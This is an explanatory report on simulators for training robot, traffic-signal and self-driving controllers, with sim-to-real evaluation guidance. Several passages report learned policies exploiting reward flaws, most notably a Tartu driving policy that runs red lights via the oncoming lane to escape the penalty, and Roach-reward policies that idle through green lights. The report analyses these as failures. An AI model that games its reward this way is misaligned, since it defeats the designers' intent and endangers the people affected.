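For *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov built the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. The most demanding was a robot hand and arm with 35 joints that had to hold a capsule while the arm swung. They looked for the largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. They left Havok out of this test because they could not get its joint control to work.

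The last column is the largest step multiplied by the number of steps each engine computed per second, which is roughly the engine's speed when it can only just hold the capsule.

| Engine | Largest step that held the capsule | Steps computed per second | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | 6,500 | 104 times faster |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 3,000 | 6 times faster |
| ODE | 0.25 ms | 6,000 | 1.5 times faster |
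| Bullet | 0.03 ms | 2,900 | 11 times slower |

The simulated hand held the capsule in every engine when the time steps were small enough. With larger steps, numerical errors changed the physics so much that the hand dropped it. ODE computed steps almost as quickly as MuJoCo but needed 64 times as many, so steps per second alone would have been a misleading measure of speed.

Erez and colleagues also measured each engine's accuracy by comparing its results at larger time steps, over short stretches, with its own results at a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. MuJoCo was the most consistent on all four systems, often by a factor of ten or more. PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. Both left out Coriolis forces, which arise when a limb moves while the body it hangs from is turning.

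MuJoCo did not perform best in every test. With 27 loose capsules falling to the floor, a typical game scene, ODE computed 23,700 steps a second and MuJoCo 3,600. Cars at a junction are more like the loose capsules than the robot hand, so game physics is less of a disadvantage for simulating them.

The test has important limits. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, although they disclosed this and offered to share their code. They used only simple shapes, and the engines have changed a great deal since. PhysX, for instance, now also has a solver that works with joint angles. Most importantly, they compared each engine with itself at a smaller time step, not with a real hand, so an engine could be consistent and still have the wrong friction.

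*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) found little research that tested engines against real measurements. It lists several comparisons between engines, in which no engine was best at every task. In one of them, PhysX did better than Bullet on simple shapes but worse on complex ones. The sensible choice therefore depends on the contacts that matter for the task.

### Switching engines in Isaac Lab 3.0

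Isaac Lab 3.0, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, lets users change the physics engine and keep much of the rest of the simulator, whereas choosing an engine used to mean choosing a whole simulator. *Isaac Lab* supplies motor models, sensors that run at different rates and tools for domain randomization, which a team working in Unity would have to build or find.

Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends*, a pre-release documentation page, describes two main physics engines. PhysX is the default and is marked "stable". Newton, an open-source engine that runs on GPUs, is marked "beta" and normally uses MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of MuJoCo. Users can switch between them with one setting if the task supports both. Newton is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in an action or a parameter would change the motion.

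Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton reached up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX. The figure comes from NVIDIA and covers one task, handling objects with a robot hand using camera images. Both the framework and the engine changed between the two measurements, so the gain may not come from Newton alone. Throughput also doesn't show whether policies transfer better. The more relevant change for realism is that Newton can simulate the bending of cables and cloth, which rigid-body physics leaves out.

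Teams can test a policy with little extra work by switching physics engines. A policy trained with PhysX can run with Newton, and a large drop in its success would suggest that it relies on a peculiarity of PhysX. This could expose faults like the flying can that Zhou and colleagues traced to PhysX. It would not reveal errors that both versions share, such as a wrong object weight.

The choice also makes published results harder to compare. Reporting that training was done "in Isaac Lab" no longer identifies the contact model, so readers also need to know the engine, the solver and their settings. Researchers are also slow to switch simulators. In Abuelsamen's survey, nine papers on robot hands from 2025 used Isaac Gym, which Isaac Lab replaced, and three used Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim, the simulator it is built on. In the part of 2026 that the survey covers, two used Isaac Gym and four used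 Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim.

### Traffic3D and the view from a camera

Traffic3D is a Unity simulator made for the junction problem. *Traffic3D* (Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis, 2019) describes junctions of several layouts, with ordinary cars, police cars, fire engines and ambulances, in sun, rain, snow and darkness. A longer paper by Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis with the same main title explains that each vehicle has mass and friction and uses simulated distance sensors to avoid collisions, overtake and give way to emergency vehicles. A Python program does the learning and exchanges messages with Unity.

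Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis (2022) trained a policy on these images in *Fully-Autonomous, Vision-based Traffic Signal Control*. Every few seconds (five in their example), the policy receives a colour picture of the junction and picks one of eight signal phases. The network is small, with three layers that process the image and one that chooses the phase. The policy gains a point for each car that gets through and loses one for each car that waits. Emergency vehicles and buses count for five points, so the policy can score higher by telling an ambulance from a van.

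The pictures measure only 100 by 100 pixels, so if a picture covered 100 metres of road, a car would be about four pixels long. Garg and colleagues found that the reduction did not harm the policy's decisions, and they argue that less detail helps it generalize to new places.

A policy trained on SUMO's vehicle counts doesn't have to detect vehicles, because the count of halted cars is exact in any weather unless the researcher adds errors. A camera-based policy has to detect the queue even when headlights glare at night, snow covers the lane markings or a bus hides the cars behind it. It can also use information that a count omits, such as vehicle type. Garg and colleagues varied the weather, light, traffic and junction layout during training, a technique called domain randomization.

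Each training update used ten episodes of 100 decisions. At five seconds per decision, one update covers about 83 minutes of traffic, and a thousand updates would take 58 days at normal speed. Traffic3D can run faster than real time, but it still has to render an image for every decision.

In simulation, the team compared the policy with a fixed timer, an adaptive controller and an earlier learned controller. They then tested the policy on images from real traffic cameras at junctions it had never encountered, and reported that it transferred well. This is good evidence that the policy can interpret real images, but it did not control the lights, so the test does not show whether its choices would have shortened the queues. In May 2022, Aston University said the researchers hoped to begin tests on real roads that year.

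Traffic3D's weak point is how its vehicles drive. Neither of the two papers that introduce it compares its traffic with measurements from a real junction. The 2022 experiments started from real traffic data for different times of day, which helps set how many cars arrive but not how quickly drivers move off or how closely they follow. Crashes can happen in Traffic3D, unlike in SUMO's basic model, but their frequency depends on how the team programmed the drivers. A photorealistic scene doesn't show whether queues clear at the right rate, and that rate determines which signal timing is best.

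### A driving simulator with invisible walls

*SLAV-Sim* (2023) uses Unity to train a car to drive itself, and is meant to be lighter than large driving simulators such as CARLA. Its separate scenes are based on the British Highway Code and include a roundabout, a motorway and a crossing with traffic lights. ML-Agents connects them to learning algorithms, and Unity's ready-made wheel component handles tyre grip and slipping.

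The simulated car measures distances with *raycasts*, straight lines that Unity extends from the car until they hit something. A painted centre line would not stop a ray, so the developers put invisible walls along the centre and edges of the road. The car can pass through the centre wall, but touching an outer wall ends the episode.

Invisible walls above the painted lines make learning easier but cause a problem for transfer, because a real distance sensor finds no wall there. A policy that steers by these walls would need another system on the real car, probably a camera and lane-detection software, to supply the same distances. Realistic tyre physics cannot solve this problem because the walls do not exist on a real road.

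The developers' choice is reasonable for their stated aim of testing algorithms quickly on modest computers. The wall shows how easily a policy can come to depend on a shortcut in a custom environment.

### The trade-offs

For the junction, the choice is between building a simulator in a game engine such as Unity and adapting an established simulator such as SUMO. For a robot, the established simulator would be MuJoCo or Isaac Lab.

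| Aspect | Built in a game engine | Established simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | High. Hu and colleagues let users change agents, senses, rewards and maps. | Limited to what the simulator models. SUMO has no cameras. |
| Build time | Short for a first scene. Kaup and colleagues rate Unity best for building environments. Behaviour and checks take longer. | Short if a suitable model exists, as for Ault and Sharon's German streets. Isaac Lab 3.0 also lets AI agents set up environments, according to Docca. |
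| Speed | Usually lower. Kaup and colleagues found that Unity scales poorly. | High for robots. Makoviychuk and colleagues reached 700,000 steps a second with a simple one. |
| Realism of images | High. Policies from Traffic3D could interpret real camera images. | None in SUMO, good in Isaac Lab. |
| Realism of behaviour | Depends on the team. Corsi and colleagues chose their water settings by trial. | Better documented but not guaranteed. SUMO and CityFlow disagree widely in jams. |
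| Comparability | Low. Garg and colleagues had to run the rival controllers in their own simulator. | Higher, if papers also report the engine and settings. |
| Hidden bugs | Likely in the team's own code, which few others run. Hide-and-seek's box surfing came from a movement rule its team had written. | Still present, but more users can find them. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can to one threshold in PhysX. |
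| Upkeep | The team must keep its code working with new versions of the engine and plug-ins. | Shared, but users still have to adapt. |

Even established simulators need considerable upkeep. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for version 6.2 of Isaac Sim list a new version of the Newton physics engine, the removal of the Cortex component and a plan to stop supporting the Ubuntu 22.04 operating system. Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration* warned early users to expect breaking changes and limited documentation. A research team whose Unity project stops working when its main programmer leaves has nobody else to fix it.

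AI agents can write simulation code for both game engines and established simulators, which may shrink the difference in build time. They help less with modelling drivers' behaviour, because someone still has to measure how long real drivers wait after a light turns green.

### Coupling a game engine to another simulator

A team can also use an established simulator to compute how objects move and a game engine to draw them. Every object's position must match in both programs at all times.

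Pechinger and Lindner (2024), in *Sumonity*, coupled SUMO to Unity. In the simpler mode, Unity copies each vehicle's position from SUMO. This keeps the two in agreement, but the cars move as SUMO's do, which includes jumping sideways when they change lanes. In the more detailed mode, each Unity car has an engine, gearbox and wheels and drives after its SUMO counterpart. A controller sets the driving torque from the differences in position and speed:

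u = [15 · (p_SUMO − p_Unity) + (v_SUMO − v_Unity)] / 2

The car steers towards a point further along its SUMO path. With a minimum distance of 5 metres to that point, the car swung too wide in a right turn and strayed towards oncoming traffic. With a minimum of 8 metres, it cut the corner too much. Pechinger and Lindner chose 7 metres, which left the car up to 1.5 metres from SUMO's path. They consider the car's path more natural than SUMO's, which ignores how a real car turns.

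Timing caused other errors. SUMO updated 10 times a second and Unity 50 times, so Unity computed several steps with an out-of-date target. This kept the position error swinging between 0 and 0.5 metres. At 13.39 m/s, a car travels 1.3 metres between two SUMO updates.

In the detailed mode, information flows only from SUMO to Unity. A car that skids to a halt in Unity keeps driving in SUMO, so the traffic behind it does not stop. Sumonity also inherits SUMO's driver behaviour. Pechinger and Lindner cite comparisons in which car-following models like those in traffic simulators predicted vehicle positions with errors of 12 to 17%. Better graphics do not reduce these errors. Sumonity runs in real time, which suits a human in a driving simulator but is far too slow for training a signal controller from scratch.

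*A Holistic Framework Towards Vision-based Traffic Signal Control with Microscopic Simulation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents TrafficDojo, a hybrid training program that connects SUMO to MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator built on the game engine Panda3D.

1. TrafficDojo converts SUMO's road map into a three-dimensional scene.
2. SUMO advances the traffic, and MetaDrive adds, moves or removes its vehicles and pedestrians to match.
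3. Virtual cameras at the junction produce images of 256 by 256 pixels.
4. The policy picks a phase from the images, and both programs change their lights.
5. SUMO's figures for waiting time determine the reward.

He et al. connected MetaDrive to SUMO, so the policy learns from images while the traffic still follows SUMO's well-studied rules. Controllers trained on images were competitive with controllers given exact traffic measurements. The team chose MetaDrive over CARLA, which can also connect to SUMO, because CARLA renders too slowly for this kind of training. MetaDrive can reach 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC, but rendering one image for each of 50 million decisions would still take 46 hours, so running several copies in parallel would be worthwhile.

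The same division of labour works for robots. Kaup and colleagues list a MuJoCo plug-in for Unity, which lets a team keep Unity's editor and graphics while MuJoCo computes the joints and contacts. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) does this in Unreal, with MuJoCo as the only physics engine. Its developers rejected Chaos, Unreal's own physics engine, because it is good at explosions and particles but not designed for precise joints or soft contacts. One limit is that Unreal's smoke and dust can obscure a camera's view but exert no force on the robot.

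Rendering images for every decision may be unnecessary, because software at a real junction can turn camera images into vehicle counts for the signal policy to use. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with simulated junction cameras and found that the learned controllers still improved traffic significantly when detection was imperfect, although better detection helped. A team could therefore measure how often its camera software misses a car in rain or darkness, add the same errors to SUMO's counts and train at SUMO's full speed. It would need the rendered junction only for measuring those errors and for a final test.

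## What happened when driving researchers wrote simulators for speed?

CARLA, a standard simulator in self-driving research, runs on the game engine Unreal and renders city streets realistically for simulated cameras. The rendering limits it to tens of frames a second, according to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). At 50 frames a second, a billion steps would take 231 days, as long as they would take one robot walking in real time.

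Rendering is only one source of delay in a driving simulator. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained policies that receive a labelled overhead map instead of camera images. In a recent CARLA benchmark, restarting a scene could still take up to 60 seconds. After the researchers removed many such delays, simulating and learning from 10 million steps took 32 hours on one GPU, or about 87 steps a second.

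### Boxes, lines and copies of one policy

Several groups have written simulators that don't render images. Each car is a box with a position, size and speed, and the road is a set of lines and points. The policy receives these as a list of numbers, so a real car would need other software to get the same numbers from its cameras.

The other cars also need drivers. Recorded drivers don't react when the learner does something new, and hand-written rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. In *self-play*, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so every car produces training data and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

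In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple used self-play in the Gigaflow simulator. They simulated 38,400 scenes at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. The scenes used eight artificial maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which Gigaflow randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored. Each road user started in a random place and had to reach random goals. The reward favoured reaching goals and staying in lane, and penalized collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration.

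If all the copies drove alike, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. The program therefore drew separate reward weights for each road user, so one might be penalized lightly for running red lights and another heavily for collisions. Each copy received its own weights as input but not those of the others. This is domain randomization applied to driving style. Because the policy takes the weights as input, engineers can also make it more cautious after training by changing them.

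Gigaflow simulated and learned from 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second. A full run covered a trillion steps, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The cars drove 1.6 billion km, passing over each stretch of lane nearly 12 million times on average. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

Most of this driving taught the policy little, because a car going straight between junctions usually does about as well as the critic predicts. The training program therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and learned from the surprising ones. Some skills still took a very long time to learn. After 5 billion training steps, cars in the far lane usually failed to merge when an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 billion steps, all cars merged reliably.

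### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a fully trained Gigaflow car travels more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The researchers measured the 3 million km inside Gigaflow. For this test they reduced the random noise, had the cars make decisions more often and gave every driver reward weights that put safety first. Each car met only careful copies of itself, on the kind of roads it had trained on, and no driver was drunk or looking at a phone. Police reports also miss many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but the difference in conditions distorts the comparison far more. The result doesn't give a crash rate for real streets,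 but it shows that the policy can run a stable simulated city for a very long time, which is useful for testing other policies.

Tests in other simulators are better evidence. Without further training, the same policy beat the previous best results on CARLA and on two benchmarks built from recorded drives, nuPlan and Waymax, though it had trained on none of the recordings. In Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a benchmark car swerved into it or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

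In the tests that the team describes as driving among human drivers, the roads and starting positions came from real recordings, but variants of a car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controlled the other vehicles. Each scenario in the two benchmarks lasted only 8 to 14 seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work took place in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road.

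People may also follow different driving conventions from the policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, and driving is not zero-sum. In chess, a policy that its own copy cannot beat is hard for anyone to beat. But copies of a driving policy could learn that the faster car always goes first at a narrow gap, which would work until one of them met a person who expected something else.

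Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the same policy but are incompatible with people. To address this, they add a small amount of human driving data and, during training, penalize the policy for straying from a second policy that imitates people.

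### Headline speeds and measured speeds

GPUDrive and PufferDrive are two other driving simulators written for speed. GPUDrive runs on Madrona, an engine that simulates many game worlds together on a GPU, and its developers reported roughly a million steps a second. PufferDrive, a later open-source simulator, is written in C. Both projects measure speed in *agent-steps*, so one step of a scene with 50 cars counts as 50.

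Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, measured both simulators alongside their own, TerraZero. The table gives agent-steps per second under their set-up.

| Simulator | One consumer GPU | One server GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 745,000 |
| TerraZero | 560,000 | 1,300,000 |

In Wu and colleagues' test, which was meant to reflect realistic conditions, GPUDrive ran about 45 times slower than its headline speed. Its developers had measured that speed on very large batches of scenes. The comparison probably favours TerraZero, since Wu and colleagues know best how to tune their own program. Even so, a gap this large means that headline speed is a poor guide to how long a training run will take.

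Gigaflow's policy network can make 7.4 million decisions a second while collecting experience, but simulation and learning together process 1.2 million steps a second. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow's speed as 530,000 and attribute that figure to its developers, though it is less than half the 1.2 million in the developers' main text.

TerraZero simulates traffic on the CPU and runs its neural network on the GPU, the same split that worked for Jia and colleagues' robots. Wu and colleagues used the speed to make the scenes more varied. They took road layouts from real maps and added construction zones, crashed cars, parked buses and people crossing mid-block. Gigaflow's scenes contained only stationary obstacles and road users controlled by the policy.

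On nuPlan's standard test, TerraZero's policy scored 94.2 out of 100 and Gigaflow's 93.8. TerraZero had trained on nuPlan's maps and Gigaflow had not, so the small difference doesn't settle which approach is better. A replay of the human driver's recorded path scored only 82. The simulated traffic reacts to the car instead of repeating what the real traffic did, so a path that was safe on the road can end in a collision. A score above 90 therefore doesn't mean a policy drives better than a person.

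### Tartu's attempt with open tools

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) want to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they worked towards Gigaflow's results with PufferDrive, training on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They tried a Deep Sets network, which resembles Gigaflow's but adds memory, and a Transformer, which can relate every object in the scene to every other.

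In early runs, the simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, so the team added a limit on tyre grip. The team also randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, and hid this from the policy. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond in a more complicated way.

The table gives the final scores, all out of 100. On the three CARLA benchmarks, the score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

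| Benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV (CARLA) | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 (CARLA) | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The Transformer's worst problem was running red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between their simulator's rule and CARLA's. Their simulator counted a violation when a car touched the stop line on red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. The stop line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the policy drove around it in the oncoming lane and ran the red light without a penalty.

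The car also violated stop signs. The team had given no reward for stopping, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when the car had no one to give way to. In 14%, the car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policies also relied on other drivers to cooperate. When a policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both would brake and then wait indefinitely. In 63 test scenes on the Tartu map, a car on a main road met one coming from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. It had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority, and driving this way would confuse a human driver.

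The car also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the car drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes and usually passed behind them in the rest. In other tests, cars left their planned route when stopped traffic blocked the way, or stopped halfway through a tight turn even though there was room to finish it.

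This was only an approximate repeat of Gigaflow, with networks about a tenth of the size, each trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. The Deep Sets network got 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer got 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. More experience would probably help with merging and tight turns, but it is less likely to fix the red-light problem, because that flaw is in the reward. Sisask and colleagues propose both more training and better rewards.

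Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, also found that extra self-play brings diminishing returns. Most of a well-trained policy's remaining failures were timeouts, in which a car kept giving way or sat in a deadlock, and more practice mostly repeated the same failures. Their program instead loads a saved state from before the failure and tries again with other reward weights, such as those of a more aggressive driver. It keeps an attempt only if the car reaches its goal and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else. It then trains the policy to copy the attempts it kept. A billion steps of this method improved a policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps.

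### Training in a faster copy of CARLA

Jaeger and colleagues kept CARLA but made a separate copy of its benchmark program for training. Each simulator instance stayed in one town to avoid loading new maps, and the program computed routes in advance. They scored every policy with the original, slower code to keep comparisons with other methods fair.

Scoring on the original benchmark also guards against errors introduced by the shortcuts. If a change made for speed altered the task, a policy could do well in the copy and badly in the original, and only a test on the original would reveal it. The Tartu team's red-light violations are an example of this, since most of them didn't count as violations under the rules of the team's own simulator.

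Jaeger and colleagues also simplified the reward. Roach, an earlier CARLA policy, had earned points at every step for driving at the right speed, in the right position and in the right direction. Because the right speed at a red light is zero, some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. CaRL's reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ · Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each factor pₜ is 1 when the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and less than 1 when it doesn't. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a further penalty T. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route, so waiting earns nothing.

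This simple reward gives the policy fewer hints. With 256 samples per gradient update, it led to a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for Roach's reward. With 1,024 samples, the score with the simple reward rose to 38, while the score with Roach's reward fell to 2. Larger batches let the team use more simulators in parallel. They trained for 300 million steps in a week on eight GPUs, and the score reached 64, compared with 31 after 10 million steps.

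CaRL's score of 64 on Longest6 is not comparable with Gigaflow's 92, because CaRL was tested on a newer version in which traffic moves two to three times as fast. Both ran the same nuPlan test with reactive traffic, where CaRL scored 90.6 after 500 million training steps and Gigaflow scored 93.8 after 2,000 times as many. CaRL trained in nuPlan itself, so the small difference suggests that a good match between training and test can replace a great deal of experience.

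### Adding crude images

A policy that receives exact positions also receives the position of a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, which no camera could show. Two simulators published in 2026 instead give the policy rough pictures, with cars as coloured boxes and no textures or realistic lighting.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) added such images to PufferDrive in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Their simulator, Gigapixel, handles 50,000 agent-steps a second on one GPU. Training large image networks from scratch by self-play takes too much computation, so the team used a teacher network that had learned by self-play from exact positions. A student network drove all the cars using only images, and was trained to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached.

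To adapt the policy to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues retrained only the part of the network that interprets images, using matched pairs of simulated and real pictures. The resulting policy, which had not learned from any human driving paths, scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator made from recordings, while the best rival scored 38.1. However, it completed only about half of each route on average, and HUGSIM is still a simulator, so its scores don't measure driving on real roads.

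Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, object that a student learns to copy decisions based on things it cannot see, such as braking for a hidden cyclist. They instead trained a policy called Alberti directly from images, without a teacher, for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. It drove nearly as well as a policy trained on exact positions. It also slowed down where its view ended and sped up once the road was clear, which a policy with full information has less reason to do.

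Pictura reaches up to 500,000 agent-steps a second, ten times as many as Gigapixel. But on the same GPU and with matching images, its renderer was only 1.4 to 4.1 times as fast as Gigapixel's. Alberti has driven on road layouts from real recordings, but only in images rendered by Pictura. Yin and colleagues leave real camera images to future work.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Some of the controllers in the largest field test of traffic-smoothing cars, as of 2023, learned in a much simpler simulator. In November 2022, a group of universities put 100 Nissan Rogues into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the same highway where Zhang and colleagues' policy later set speed limits. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. Their policy adjusted the speed and following distance settings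 of the cars' own cruise control.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) did not train in SUMO, which they had used before, because they would have had to calibrate the road, the car-following model and the lane changes before the traffic waves looked right, and simulating thousands of cars took too long. Instead, they recorded real drives on a 14.5 km stretch of the highway and wrote a single-lane simulator. The first car replays a recording, and one car with the learned policy and 24 simulated human drivers follow it.

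Replaying the leader is reasonable here because drivers respond mainly to the car ahead of them. What the learned car does affects those behind it, and the simulator computes their reactions with the Intelligent Driver Model:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)))

A driver at speed v accelerates towards a desired speed v₀, but less strongly as the gap s shrinks towards the desired gap s*. That desired gap grows with the driver's speed and with Δv, the speed at which the driver approaches the car ahead. T is the preferred time gap, s₀ is the distance kept at a standstill, and a and b set how hard the driver accelerates and brakes. The exponent δ controls how acceleration fades near the desired speed. The team chose values that make small disturbances grow from car to car, as they do in real traffic waves.

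Training used little data. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version of the controller that learned from random 50-second pieces of four recorded drives with different wave patterns. Recordings of free-flowing traffic would have slowed learning because they contain no waves to smooth.

In simulation, one policy improved fuel economy by up to 23% when a sudden slowdown travelled through the traffic, but it cut average speed by 27.5% in free-flowing traffic. The team therefore used it only below 60 miles per hour and a second policy above that. On a congested drive from the recordings, with 4% of the cars controlled this way, the two policies together raised fuel economy by 9.1%.

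The road tests ran into problems that were not in the simulator. The controller was meant to run only westbound, so the program checked whether the car's latitude was rising. In standing traffic, small GPS errors made some cars appear to move backwards, and the controller switched off. The team replaced the check with a comparison against a map. More than 80 cars used ordinary cruise control on Monday, and bad weather stopped the main test on Tuesday. Problems with the server that sent out speed plans affected the tests on Wednesday and Thursday. All 100 cars ran the learned controller on Friday.

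The team measured the effect with 276 cameras on poles along 4.2 miles of the highway and software that tracked every vehicle. Jang and colleagues report that the controlled cars appeared to reduce the waves on several measures, but they call this preliminary. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post on Berkeley's AI research blog, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. That figure doesn't cover the whole highway and isn't directly comparable with the 9.1% from simulation. Because 100 learned controllers ran for only one full day, ordinary differences between days could also explain part of any change from Monday.

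The test also does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. One of the 100 cars ran a hand-designed controller, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that this single car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic.

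## How can one tell what a simulated result says about the real world?

Suppose a learned controller cuts the average wait at the junction from 40 seconds to 30 in SUMO. An engineer might conclude that the controller is good in SUMO, that its algorithm is better than a rival's, that the controller would beat the other available controllers on the real road, or that real drivers would wait 30 seconds. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

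| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This policy is good in this simulator | Many fresh episodes that played no part in training or choosing the policy |
| This algorithm is better than that one | Several training runs of each, with similar tuning, under the conditions in which people will use them |
| This policy will rank first in reality | Real trials showing that the simulator puts similar policies in the right order |
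| This policy will succeed at a given rate in reality | Real trials of this policy |

A policy's score in a simulator is easy to measure. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is about 9 percentage points after 20 episodes and 1.3 after 1,000. The usual mistake is to choose the best of many policies and score it on the same episodes, which overstates its success because the winner's score is partly luck. Scoring the chosen policy on new episodes removes this bias. Using the original benchmark, as Jaeger and colleagues did for CaRL, also catches errors that the team introduced when changing the simulator.

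Comparing algorithms takes more work than evaluating one trained policy, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one training run and a bad one in the next. A thousand test episodes can measure one policy precisely, but that policy is only one sample of what its algorithm produces. The test conditions also have to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

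At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Vandergrift and colleagues argued that researchers confuse two uses of simulators. One is to solve the simulator itself, as when an engineer planning a wastewater plant wants the best controller for the simulated plant, or when AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. For this use, any method that finds a better solution is acceptable. The other is to stand in for an environment where the agent will keep learning after deployment. In that environment, the agent cannot make copies or rewind, and its mistakes have real consequences while it learns.

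The two uses call for different measures of success. Vandergrift and colleagues ran PPO for 50 million steps with 20 random seeds. Its return rose and then collapsed, but a saved copy of the best policy kept performing well. This is a good result if the goal is to solve the simulator, since only the saved policy is needed, but a bad one if the simulator stands in for learning in deployment, because the agent eventually got worse as it kept learning.

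Tuning raises a similar problem. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, has 25 settings, and researchers usually try many values, restart the simulator for each and discard the failures. In a real city, a badly tuned controller would cause traffic jams that could not be undone. Researchers also tend to pause learning and test the policy without its random exploratory actions, which gives higher scores than the agent earns while learning. Vandergrift and colleagues ran two examples, with DQN and SAC, and found the difference noticeable but not large.

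Their clearest example is PQN, a relative of DQN that learns quickly by running up to 1,024 copies of a simulator. They trained it for five million steps on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, with 30 seeds for each setting. By default, PQN collects 4,096 transitions before each update, 32 from each of 128 copies. With one copy and the other settings unchanged, it had only 32 transitions per update and performed worse. Collecting all 4,096 from the single copy fixed this, but learning was then much slower than with 128 copies.

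At a real junction, 4,096 decisions take more than 11 hours, so the controller could update its policy about twice a day. With 128 simulated junctions running in real time, the same number of decisions would take just over five minutes. An engineer who chose PQN for its speed in published tests would not get that speed at the real junction.

Vandergrift and colleagues consider five replies, one of which is that a paper's aim is always clear from its context. They give DreamerV3 as a counterexample. It learned its own model of Minecraft, which suggests the game was a stand-in for the real world, because the system could otherwise have planned in the game itself. But it also trained on 64 copies of the game, which suggests the aim was to solve Minecraft.

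They also respond to the objection that everyone already knows reinforcement learning does worse in deployment. They agree that it usually does, but argue that better algorithms can reduce many of the difficulties, such as partial observations, while no algorithm can create a second copy of a real environment. They accept that researchers may use every advantage of simulation now and close the gap later, as long as papers state which advantages they used. They reject the view that exploiting a simulator is always poor design, because it would rule out valuable results in Go, poker and chip design.

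The fifth reply treats sim-to-real transfer as a case of solving a simulator, whereas Vandergrift and colleagues treat it as a separate use. Their distinction still applies to the stages of transfer. A junction controller that trains in SUMO and then stays fixed can use every advantage of simulation, but one that keeps learning at the junction needs an algorithm that has been shown to work on a single stream of experience.

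The distinction is less clear for fleets. Vandergrift and colleagues would count a recommendation service with many users as one environment. By the same reasoning, a thousand identical warehouse robots could form one environment, and a test with a thousand simulated robots might represent them fairly. The group's experiments are also small, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how many published comparisons it affects.

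### Measuring agreement with real trials

To find out whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, a team runs the same policies in simulation and on real hardware, matching the tasks and starting positions as closely as it can, and compares the scores.

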